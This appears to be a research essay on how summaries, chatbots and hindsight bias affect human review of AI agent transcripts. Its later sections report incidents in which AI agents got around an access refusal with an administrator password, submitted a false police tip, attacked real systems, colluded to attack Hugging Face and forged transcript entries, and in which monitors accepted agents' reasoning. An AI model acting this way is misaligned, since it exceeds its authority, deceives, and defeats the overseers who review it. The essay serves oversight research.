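*Generating the Past* (2025) tested whether people learn from accurate AI-written summaries of historical events, such as the student protests of the Third World Liberation Front. The second of its two experiments had 1,907 participants, chosen to resemble the population of the United States. People gained factual knowledge from the summaries whether or not they knew that an AI had written them. Labeling a text as AI-written seems to make little difference to how much readers take from it, which is harmful when the text is wrong.

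An experiment with pictures, sometimes cited as further proof that labels fail, is weaker evidence. The MIT Media Lab describes a study in which 200 people looked at images and later saw either the same images or AI-altered versions. Those who saw AI-generated videos of altered images had 2.05 times as many false recollections as those who saw the originals again. Flam (2025), in *AI Doesn't Just Lie, It Can Make You Believe It*, notes that the participants knew from the start that they would see AI-made content. Knowing this didn't make them immune, but we can't tell whether it helped because there was no comparison group that didn't know.

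A label can also work only while the reader remembers it. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) studied people who came up with ideas and then elaborated on them, doing each step with or without an AI. When they did both steps alone, they later identified the source of the idea correctly 92.4% of the time. When the AI supplied the idea and they elaborated on it alone, the figure was 37.7%. With two possible sources, guessing would give 50%, so many people must have taken the AI's ideas for their own. They remembered the ideas themselves much better, with recognition above 87% in every condition.

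Reviewers often do something similar. They take a finding from a summary, look up a few steps and write a paragraph about it in their own words. If the result also holds for reviewers, they could later believe they had found the point in the transcript themselves, even if the summary was clearly labeled when they read it. Whether it holds is very uncertain, since inventing ideas is a different task from reviewing evidence. But the possibility is consistent with Anthropic's trial, in which most of the data analysts repeated the agent's arguments and few mentioned the agent.

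Labelling a text "Written by AI" is also a weaker measure than warning readers that it may contain false details, because readers have to decide for themselves what the label implies. Warnings did reduce the misinformation effect in the meta-analysis of fifty years of research.

### When the original is also a text

People in the road-sign experiment compared a text with a video, not with another text as a reviewer does. Two other experiments are closer to the reviewer's task.

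In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people each read one of three articles, about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. After a short unrelated task, they were split into five groups of 36. One group did nothing further before the test. Two groups read a GPT-4o summary of the article, which was honest for one group and contained some misinformation for the other. The last two discussed the article with a GPT-4o chatbot, again in an honest and a misleading version. Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the article. Ten of the points had appeared, and five were false.

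This study has the group that the road-sign experiment seems to lack, so it can separate help from harm. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that people who read the misleading summary had slightly more false memories than people who read the honest summary or none, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The same was true of their memory for the real points. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write in their abstract that the misleading summary increased false memories, which is true of the averages but suggests a stronger effect than the statistics support. In Flam's column, Pataranutaporn adds that people who received misleading summaries or chats retained less of the true information. For the summaries, that difference may also be due to chance.

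People who talked to the misleading chatbot had more false memories and fewer true ones than any other group, and they were also the least confident in what they remembered. *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, a blog post about the study, reports that they had 2.92 times as many false memories as the group that did nothing. In one example from the post, the chatbot was discussing the shoplifting article when it mentioned a rumour that government security grants for small shops were a pretext for surveillance. It then immediately asked what the person thought about balancing security and privacy. To answer, the person had to treat the false claim as background, which may have made it easier to remember and harder to question.

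Does the weak result for summaries contradict the road-sign experiment? Probably not, because several differences between the studies would reduce the effect:

- Participants read the summary shortly after the article, when they still had a fresh memory to compare it with. In the road-sign experiment they waited at least a day.
- They had to say whether a point had appeared in the article, which made them think about where they had read it. In the wallet-theft experiment of 1986, a question about sources reduced the effect as well.
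- They could answer "unsure", so nobody had to guess.

The groups were also small. With 36 people in each of two groups, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.66 standard deviations, and the chance is lower if it compares several groups. The average misinformation effect in the fifty-year meta-analysis was 0.735, and a real effect half that size could easily have gone undetected.

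A newer and larger experiment supports the explanation based on delay. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, gave 432 people an accurate text about a police call to a domestic-violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained misinformation. The misinformation significantly impaired their memory and changed how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the situation of a reviewer who reads about a run one day and receives a summary of it the next.

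This result may not carry over to transcripts, because the first text was a summary far shorter than any transcript. The abstract also mentions only accurate and false reports, so the effect may again combine the help from accurate reports with the harm from false ones. Spearing and colleagues also tested two safeguards, asking people to look actively for errors and showing them footage from an officer's body camera. Both largely worked, which gives some reason to hope that going back to the transcript would protect a reviewer.

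The experiments suggest that a false summary does modest harm when people read it in the same sitting as the original, and can do a lot when they read it a day or more later. None of these experiments with AI-written text varied only the delay before the summary, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. But the slide experiments of 1978 did vary the timing, and the misleading question did more harm when it came long after the slides, just before the test.

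### Questioning a chatbot about the record

Reviewers increasingly ask a model questions about a transcript instead of reading a fixed summary. The strong result for the misleading chatbot makes this look dangerous. An earlier experiment by mostly the same researchers helps explain why.

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery. One of the four groups then took a memory test straight away. The other three first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false. One of these was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

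The three groups answered the same questions. The first filled in an online form, and the second answered a chatbot that followed a fixed script. The third talked to a chatbot that used a language model to respond to each answer, with instructions to agree and give encouragement. When someone accepted the premise of the question about the car, this chatbot told them they were correct, added details about what the camera had probably recorded, and praised their attention.

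All participants took a memory test right away and another one a week later. The figures are the average percentage of the five false details that people accepted:

| | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions before the test | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed with people | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% figure is the share of false details that users accepted, an average of 1.82 out of five, though the paper sometimes describes it as the share of users who were misled. The proportion of users who accepted at least one false detail was probably higher.

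As Chan and colleagues emphasise, false memories from the agreeable chatbot were as common after a week as on the first day. But the comparison group, who had answered no questions, caught up somewhat. People who had talked to the agreeable chatbot accepted 25.6 percentage points more of the false details than the comparison group on the first day, and 16.4 points more a week later. The comparison group may have picked up some false details from the first test or forgotten more of the video. After a week, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than the comparison group, while the online form no longer made a reliable difference to confidence.

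The comparison between the two chatbots is the most useful one for reviewers. The scripted chatbot did about as much harm as the online form, with no statistically reliable difference between them, so a chat window alone seems to add little harm. The agreeable chatbot did significantly more harm than either because its feedback confirmed people's mistakes and built on them.

The online form resembles a misleading summary more closely than either chatbot does, because people read false details in a fixed text and get no response. It roughly doubled the number of false memories on the first day. The risk to someone reading a summary therefore depends mostly on which false details it contains. Every reviewer reads the same text, so a colleague who finds an error can correct it once for everybody.

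A chatbot's account depends on what the reviewer asks, so each reviewer gets a different one. In Chan's experiment the chatbot asked the leading questions, but a reviewer's own questions can also contain false assumptions. Someone who has read the self-report from the database migration might ask, "Who approved the login at step 230?" Nobody did, so a good chatbot would say that it found no approval. One that tended to agree with users might name the person who ordered the migration and argue that their instruction covered the password. The reviewer would then have a confident but wrong answer, and a second reviewer wouldn't see the error unless they read the conversation log.

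The researchers told one MIT chatbot to slip in falsehoods and the other to agree with people. The honest chatbot in *Slip Through the Chat* did not produce the same effect, and a reviewer can ask an honest chatbot to quote the steps behind an answer. These experiments show how much damage a misleading conversation can do, but not how often an ordinary model would mislead someone who questions it about a transcript.

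## Does knowing how an incident ended distort the review of it?

In most of the memory experiments, the later account contained something false, but a true statement can also distort a reviewer's judgment if it reveals how the run ended. People who know an outcome tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was (hindsight bias). They also tend to judge a decision by its result, even when the result was partly luck (outcome bias). Incident reviewers are especially exposed to both biases because a review usually starts only after something has gone wrong.

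### What people think they would have known

Baruch Fischhoff reported the classic experiments in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Students in Israel read a short passage about an obscure event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. One group did not learn the ending, and each of the other four read that a different ending was the true one. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage.

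Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the average was 21% among students who did not know the ending and 38% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. The Gurkhas had actually lost, so the effect didn't depend on the reported ending being true. Students who read different endings also disagreed about which facts in the passage mattered. Knowing how a run ended may likewise change which steps a reviewer considers important.

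It can be reasonable to rate an outcome as more likely after learning that it happened, so Fischhoff also asked students to answer as if they did not know the ending, or to predict the answers of students who didn't. They still gave the reported ending too high a probability. Asking a reviewer to ignore the outcome is therefore unlikely to remove the distortion.

Psychologists now distinguish three parts of hindsight bias, described in *Hindsight Bias* (Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs, 2012). The first is misremembering one's own forecast. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events during President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow, and later to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, about three quarters remembered giving higher estimates than they had. A manager who approved the database migration thinking it fairly safe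 might similarly remember having had doubts.

The second part is a belief that the outcome was inevitable, and the third is a belief that someone could have foreseen it. People can hold one belief without the other. After an earthquake, for example, they may think it was bound to happen but that nobody could have predicted the day. In a review of the migration, a reviewer who saw the outcome as inevitable would be too sure that the administrator's password led to the lost orders. That mistake about causes could lead to the wrong repair. A reviewer who saw the outcome as foreseeable would be too sure that the agent had reason to expect the loss when it logged in, which is a mistake about blame.

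The average effect is modest. Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham (1991) combined 122 studies in *The Hindsight Bias* and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it more likely. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues (2004), covers 95 studies and gives an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). The two results nearly agree, since a correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations between groups of equal size. At 0.39, a typical person who knew the outcome would give a higher estimate than about 65% of the people who didn't. Many of these studies used general-knowledge questions, so the average may be a poor guide to professional reviews.

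### The same care with a worse ending

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate other people's decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and lengthen his life, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. In some versions the operation succeeded, and in others the patient died.

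The students knew everything relevant that the physician knew, including the 8% risk, so the outcome gave them no more evidence about the quality of the decision. They still rated the decision higher when the patient survived. Those Baron and Hershey asked said they should not take outcomes into account. Sriraj Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated one of the experiments with 692 people and found the same pattern.

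Stating the risk also separates outcome bias from hindsight bias. A reader who accepts that the risk was 8% can't think the death was more foreseeable than that, but may still think less of the physician. Someone reviewing an agent rarely has such a number, so both biases can affect the review. The reviewer may overestimate the risk the agent took and also rate the agent lower because the risk came true.

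For *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each. The care was identical, but a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one temporary. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who didn't know the purpose of the study, whether the care was appropriate. Each anaesthetist saw only one version of a case.

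The ending made a statistically significant difference in 15 of the 21 pairs. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The care was the same in both versions, so the difference must come from something else. The study can't show which version drew the fairer ratings, and reviewers may have been too lenient about temporary injuries rather than too harsh about permanent ones.

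Of the experiments on outcome knowledge described here, this one is the closest to incident review, because experts judged work in their own field from a written account. However, they had no full record to consult, and a reviewer of an agent usually has a transcript. It is unclear how much the transcript would help, because knowing the ending may also influence which steps the reviewer reads.

### What a tidy account leaves out

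David Woods, an engineer who studies how people work with complex machines, and several colleagues applied this work to accident investigations in *Behind Human Error* (1994). They argued that an investigator who knows how an accident ended can trace back through the decisions that led to it, and each decision then looks like a choice between one safe option and one dangerous one. The people involved had many more options and didn't know which ones were dangerous.

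Richard Cook, Woods and Charlotte Miller (1998) call such an account a "first story" in *A Tale of Two Stories*. It is short, begins with the harm and is usually about a person's mistake. The "second story" covers the conditions in which that person worked, such as competing goals, confusing equipment and the many times the same way of working had gone well. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, argues in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* that people's actions usually made sense to them, given what they knew, what they were paying attention to and what they were trying to achieve, so a reviewer can't explain those actions by saying what people should have done instead.

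Such an account could leave out the steps between the refusal and the login in the database migration. Suppose that at step 215 the agent opens a maintenance guide stating that migrations normally run under the administrator account, which seems to allow the login. At step 221 it finds a notice that only finance staff may view the billing tables, which seems to forbid it. The original instruction also requires the migration to finish before the office opens. The summary "the agent was refused access and used an administrator password" would be true, but it would omit the conflict that the reviewer has to judge.

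A second story can also mislead, because if every action made sense to whoever took it, a reviewer could excuse anything by describing that point of view sympathetically enough. Accident researchers developed these methods mainly to study trained professionals, who usually want to avoid accidents. An AI agent's written reasoning may be incomplete, or training may have shaped it to sound acceptable. It is still worthwhile to reconstruct what information the agent had, but the reviewer should treat the agent's explanation of its actions as evidence that could be wrong.

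### When a reviewer needs the ending

One reply is that an incident review needs the outcome. A reviewer asking why two hours of orders disappeared has to start with the missing orders, and would then find the restored table, the incomplete backup and the deletion at step 355. A reviewer who didn't know the outcome would see the deletion as one command among hundreds and have no obvious reason to ask how often the company made backups.

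The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further in *Hindsight Bias Is Not a Bias* (2019). He argues that learning that something happened can be a good reason to believe that the evidence beforehand pointed towards it. Suppose that half of all agents are careless and lose data in 20% of their runs, while the careful half lose data in 2%. A reviewer who knows only that a run lost data should conclude that the agent was probably careless:

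(0.5 × 0.20) ÷ (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.91

That inference is sound because the reviewer knows nothing else about how careful the agent was. If the transcript shows exactly what the agent checked before it deleted the table, the loss adds little evidence about its care. The students in Baron and Hershey's study were in that position, since they had everything relevant that the physician knew. Transcripts usually leave some room for doubt, so the ending is still some evidence of how careful the agent was. But a reviewer can easily count it twice, first to infer that the agent was careless and then to reread an ambiguous step as a sign of carelessness.

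Whether the ending helps or harms therefore depends on the question. For the migration, the main questions divide roughly as follows:

| Question | Use of the ending |
|---|---|
| What caused the loss of the orders? | Necessary, because the inquiry starts from the loss |
| Did the password make the deletion possible? | Necessary, because the reviewer must know which table the agent deleted |
| Was the warning clear at step 230? | Harmful, because the loss came 125 steps later |
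| Should the agent have stopped and asked before it logged in? | Harmful, for the same reason |
| How dangerous was the login? | Useful, but only as one of many possible endings |

A reviewer might answer the third and fourth questions after reading the transcript only up to step 230. A judgment that the refusal was an obvious instruction to stop would then not depend on what happened to the orders table.

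### Two endings for one login

Suppose two reviewers each receive a one-paragraph summary of the migration. The first reviewer's summary begins, "An AI agent destroyed customer orders after getting around an access refusal." The second reviewer's summary describes a run in which the agent never deletes the table. It begins, "The agent completed the migration before the office opened. It used an administrator account for the billing tables." The two runs are identical up to step 354, so the reviewers should reach the same verdict on the login.

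The first summary makes the password look like the start of the disaster, so the company might tighten its password rules without checking whether the agent's ordinary account could have deleted the table anyway. The second summary reports a success and mentions the administrator account as a detail, so a reviewer could easily approve the run even though the agent reached restricted records with a password nobody had given it.

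The second mistake may be more dangerous because harmless endings are far more common. If one unauthorised login in 50 led to a serious loss and the rest did no visible damage, a company that reviewed only the losses would examine 2% of the breaches. Its reviewers might judge those few very harshly while everyone came to believe, from the other 98%, that such logins were fine.

A real case from Philadelphia had a harmless ending of this kind. During an automated test by Anthropic in July 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up and carried out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026), a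 filter removed the tip as spam before it reached detectives.

The filter had nothing to do with the model's choice. If the same sentences had reached a detective, they could have wasted police time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. Reviewers can also easily be unfair to the people who wrote the test's instructions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions forbade the model to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, among other things, but did not rule out submitting forms. That gap looks obvious to someone who knows about the murder tip. To judge the instructions fairly, a reviewer would have to ask what the writers could have expected on a random web page, where most forms are probably search boxes and newsletter sign-ups. Even so, nothing in the instructions gave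 the model a reason to invent a witness.

### AISI's review of its cyber tests

According to AISI, the team running the test started to review the agent's activity within minutes of the security alert on 28 July 2026, and soon found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a public software project. Over the following hours and days, the team reviewed all 122 runs by "combining automated transcript scanning with expert manual analysis". In its public account, AISI doesn't say whether the scanning used a language model, or how many of the transcripts a person read in full. If the software chose which passages the experts saw, they could have missed anything it missed.

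AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. It attributed 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same number. Mythos 5 therefore acted beyond its task in nine of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The other five models had 44 runs between them and no recorded cases.

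Even this careful account omits a detail in its opening, which describes a single challenge that AISI ran 122 times. Further down, AISI explains that it was comparing two simulated networks, and the technical report quoted by Willison (2026) also refers to two challenges. A reader can correct this small slip only because AISI also published the longer technical report, which runs to 35 pages according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

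AISI found no resulting real-world harm in its investigation, but it rightly assessed each action for the harm it could have caused. It also warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert. In one case, a human maintainer refused to accept the malicious code.

Hindsight may have had more influence on AISI's judgment of itself. The institute had allowed agents to use the internet in these tests, and it now says that it didn't reconsider this quickly enough as the models improved. AISI's list of publications includes an announcement from 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. The announcement is good evidence that AISI knew its agents broke rules, but weaker evidence that it could have foreseen what they would do next. Cheating on a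 test is very different from inventing identities to pressure a stranger, and AISI says that it had not seen agents target real people in this way before. Someone who knows how the incident ended will probably still read the announcement as an obvious warning.

Anthropic's assessment devotes one chapter to the most serious Mythos 5 transcript and another to the remaining eight. That is a sensible way to describe the misconduct, but to find out why it happened in those nine runs, a reviewer would also want to compare them with the 34 in which Mythos 5 stayed within its task. Some of those agents may have had the same opportunity and not taken it, while others may never have come across it.

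### METR's investigation at OpenAI

A much larger incident took place in July 2026 during another test of hacking skills. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined what the agents did and why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days.

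The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. Even if the transcripts had averaged only one million tokens, one person would have needed about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed teams of sub-agents. These agents searched for patterns, sorted messages into categories, picked out passages for the investigators to read, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked samples where they could, but METR says they had to defer to these agents "to a substantial extent in practice".

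One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. Another error was subtler. An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code and had given the change a harmless-sounding label, but the analysis agent that wrote up the episode didn't clearly say that this behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another analysis agent look again, it suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound too concerning, since the other agents had approved the change.

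METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically took on the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This is nearly the opposite of hindsight bias, which may lead a person who knows about the attack to see bad intent in every step. A summariser with this tendency would produce something that looks like a second story, full of context and reasons, but lacks the judgment the reader needs. METR worried that its anecdotes might be too charitable to the agents for this reason. The summariser also had a possible conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have detected them.

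The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. METR found false entries in at least 96 of them, where agents had tested ways to disguise their actions. These entries were small and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out better-hidden ones. Reviewers can use a transcript to correct a bad summary only if the transcript is accurate.

Knowing how an incident ended can also affect which transcripts investigators receive. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These were useful for reconstructing the attack but a poor basis for estimating how often agents that could have joined did so, because an agent that stayed out would have left fewer of those signs. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they took part in the attack. With this broader data, METR could report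 that over 90% of 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in. METR says the additional visits led it to expand and revise its report significantly.

Outsiders can check METR's methods better than its evidence. The report describes how the investigators obtained and sampled the data, how they estimated what was missing, and where their classifiers had failed, but readers can't open the transcripts. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim passages of agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some others. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, and METR states that the report discloses any other removal important to the conclusions.

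OpenAI also published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, so readers can compare the two accounts. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between separate inquiries would be, because METR's work informed OpenAI's analysis and OpenAI chose which data METR received.

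### Anthropic's reports on its own agents

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the October report that disclosed the Philadelphia tip, is Anthropic's investigation of its own models. It opens by sorting the cases into four categories, such as submitting a sensitive form or working around a restriction to reach data, without saying who read the transcripts or whether a model picked them out. Anthropic notified the government agencies involved, but it doesn't name the affected organisations and gives less detail than it otherwise would, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders can therefore check very little unless an affected organisation speaks publicly. The Philadelphia police did, confirming that they had received the tip and criticising the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

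Anthropic says that the cases had minimal real-world impact and that the behaviour was much less severe than in its earlier security incidents. The first claim is about outcomes, one of which was due to a spam filter. The second claim, about what the models did, may well be right, but the lack of damage does little to support it.

Those earlier incidents show how much a first account can change. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. According to CyberScoop, the company cited a "blameless postmortem culture" and treated the fixes as its responsibility alone. Blameless postmortems are common in software engineering and owe much to accident research like Dekker's. Anthropic also said the incidents were closer to operational failures, and that Claude appeared to have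 attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation.

In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet was simulated, but the company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own words. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. A reviewer who knows that the targets were real may find the signs of this more obvious than they were at the time, so hindsight could also have produced the harsher account. Anthropic tested this possibility indirectly by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 individual tool replies from the incident, without the preceding steps. The copies were much more likely than the original agent to read the replies as signs of a real system. They lacked some of the agent's context, but they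 weren't shown the outcome, so their responses are better evidence that the signs were recognizable than the opinion of someone who had seen the damage.

Models did most of the searching for these incidents. The July report relied on an AI agent's search of about 141,000 transcripts, which missed a group of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these runs in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The researchers then analyzed the incidents mainly by reading the actions and reasoning in their transcripts.

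A model that reviews an agent's transcript can adopt the agent's view of events. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read an agent's reasoning would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor accepted the agent's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. METR saw something similar when GPT-5.6 Sol adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing.

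Anthropic released a transcript from that incident, so readers can examine it as well as compare numbers. The transcript covers one of the seven runs in the four incidents. US congressman Greg Casar had asked for the logs of the incidents disclosed in July, and he complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic's August response had not included them.

One of the July incidents ended comparatively well. An internal research model broke into other organisations' systems and stopped as soon as it identified them as real. An ordinary incident summary would probably have presented this as good judgment, if rather late. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same transcript to see what else it might have done, and in most reruns it continued the attack. The company concluded that the good ending may have been luck. Even so, its overview of the incidents gives the model a green rating,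 the least worrying, for its concern about real-world effects. That rating may be based on doubts the model expressed in its reasoning, but it may also have been partly influenced by how the original run ended.

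## Do these findings apply to reviewers of AI agents, and would they do better without summaries?

People in the experiments on anchoring and memory rated dog leashes, watched staged car crashes or analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative. A defender of summaries could accept those results and still object that reviewers are in a different situation. Reviewers can reopen the transcript when something in the summary looks doubtful, they are usually trained in the work they judge, and they don't have to rely on memory because the record is on the screen. And if an organisation banned summaries, its reviewers would read only a few transcripts, and they might miss far more in the rest than summaries leave out.

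The complaint about artificial experiments has some merit. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on human oversight of AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Several recent experiments asked people to judge agents' runs, but none varied whether a summary was accurate or whether people read it before or after the transcript. They therefore provide better evidence about the benefits of machine help than about its harms.

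### How often do people open the record?

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) followed the web browsing of 900 American adults for a month in 2025. On visits to pages with an AI summary, people opened one of the summary's cited sources about 1% of the time and clicked on an ordinary search result 8% of the time, compared with 15% on pages without a summary. But these people were looking things up for themselves, and someone who wants a museum's opening hours has little reason to check the source.

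Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, which gave them a reason to check the references. Even so, the highest click rate on references, for ChatGPT, was only about 12%. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) offers an explanation: people want sources to be available, but following them can feel like too much effort.

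The closest evidence on agents comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). In one of its studies, 12 employees of a technology company judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. They saw the answer and a condensed account of the run, with the full record on the same screen. They turned to the full record 14 times in 105 judgments. That count understates how much of the evidence they saw, because they also looked at screenshots from the run, but these had been preselected for the condensed account.

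Professional reviewers have a duty to check, so they probably open the original more often than students or people using Google do. But there appears to be no published data on how often they open it. Until there is, the fact that reviewers can reopen a transcript is weak reassurance, especially about faults they would have no reason to suspect from the summary.

### Does training protect reviewers?

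Training helps, but only to a limited extent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote code with a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, but participants found and fixed only 28 of the 71 defects (39%).

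The rate was 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. These numbers are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend is unsurprising. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

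Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, but the difference suggests that many people stopped looking once the checks had passed. Skill helps reviewers recognise a fault only if they examine the faulty part. It also doesn't ensure resistance to bias, since experienced judges and estate agents anchored on figures they should have discounted.

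A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct piece of work came in between. The tasks differed in difficulty and the groups were tiny, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, reviewers who have just seen ten good runs are less likely to notice a defect in the eleventh.

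### Do people find more faults with a machine's help?

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, tested a condensed view of agents' work on 20 regular users of AI agents. Participants watched replays of an agent doing office tasks, such as screening CVs, and judged whether it had completed them properly. In half the sessions, they saw the instruction, a progress checklist and the agent's output. In the other half, they also saw a diagram of the run, which a language model had built from the record, and could open each step to see its input and output.

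Participants judged correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram (65%) and in 7 of 23 without it (30%). But every run contained an error, so someone who distrusted everything would have scored 100%, and the study can't show whether the diagram also made people reject good work. The comparison group also had little information about how the agent had worked beyond a checklist. The result therefore shows that a condensed view is better than almost no view, but not that it is better than the transcript.

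The diagram helped most when the fault was visible in its structure. In one task, the instruction mixed up which articles should go to a chat channel and which to a spreadsheet. Five of six people noticed this with the diagram and one of six without. The diagram helped less when the agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as a location in Europe, which three of six people noticed with the diagram and two of six without. The sequence of steps was correct in that task, so people had to question the content.

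Comparing the diagram with another source, such as the instruction or the output, also seemed to help. Participants judged correctly in 11 of the 13 sessions in which they did this, and in neither of the two sessions in which they looked only at the diagram. But participants chose how to check, so those who compared sources may simply have been more careful.

The hardest task in the study also shows why reviewers still need memory when they have the transcript open. The agent was supposed to add new customer reviews to a spreadsheet. It read the reviews already there but then failed to use them to filter out the old ones. No single step looked wrong, so a person could notice the problem only by remembering the earlier step when reading the later one. Two of six people did so with the diagram, and nobody did without it. A reviewer can look up any detail they know they need, but in a run of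 400 steps they must first remember enough to notice that two steps conflict.

Participants in a study by Joshi (2026), *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, did have the full record. Ten software developers and ten people in non-technical jobs each diagnosed three failed runs by a coding agent, with a different kind of help each time. These are their average scores for identifying the cause:

| What participants received | Developers | Non-technical staff |
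|---|---|---|
| The transcript alone | 42% | 18% |
| The transcript and a chatbot's explanation | 68% | 52% |
| A structured report with a diagram and recommendations | 89% | 76% |

If these figures are anywhere near right, a machine's explanation greatly helps someone who knows that a run has failed and wants to know why. Routine review is harder because the reviewer doesn't know whether anything went wrong. The figures also need caution because each person saw only one run with each kind of help, and the paper is sometimes inconsistent, counting one planning failure among 32 failed runs in one place and putting planning failures at 43.8% in another. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a similar benefit. Its 20 participants located errors faster and more accurately in a visual version of coding agents' records than in the ordinary logs.

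The last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues is less encouraging. Twelve new participants judged the browsing agent's answers, half of which were wrong, using two displays. One was the ordinary record, which already contained short summaries of groups of steps. The other added a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant evidence. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary record and 77% with the list. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the list prevented a couple of false alarms but didn't increase the number of errors caught.

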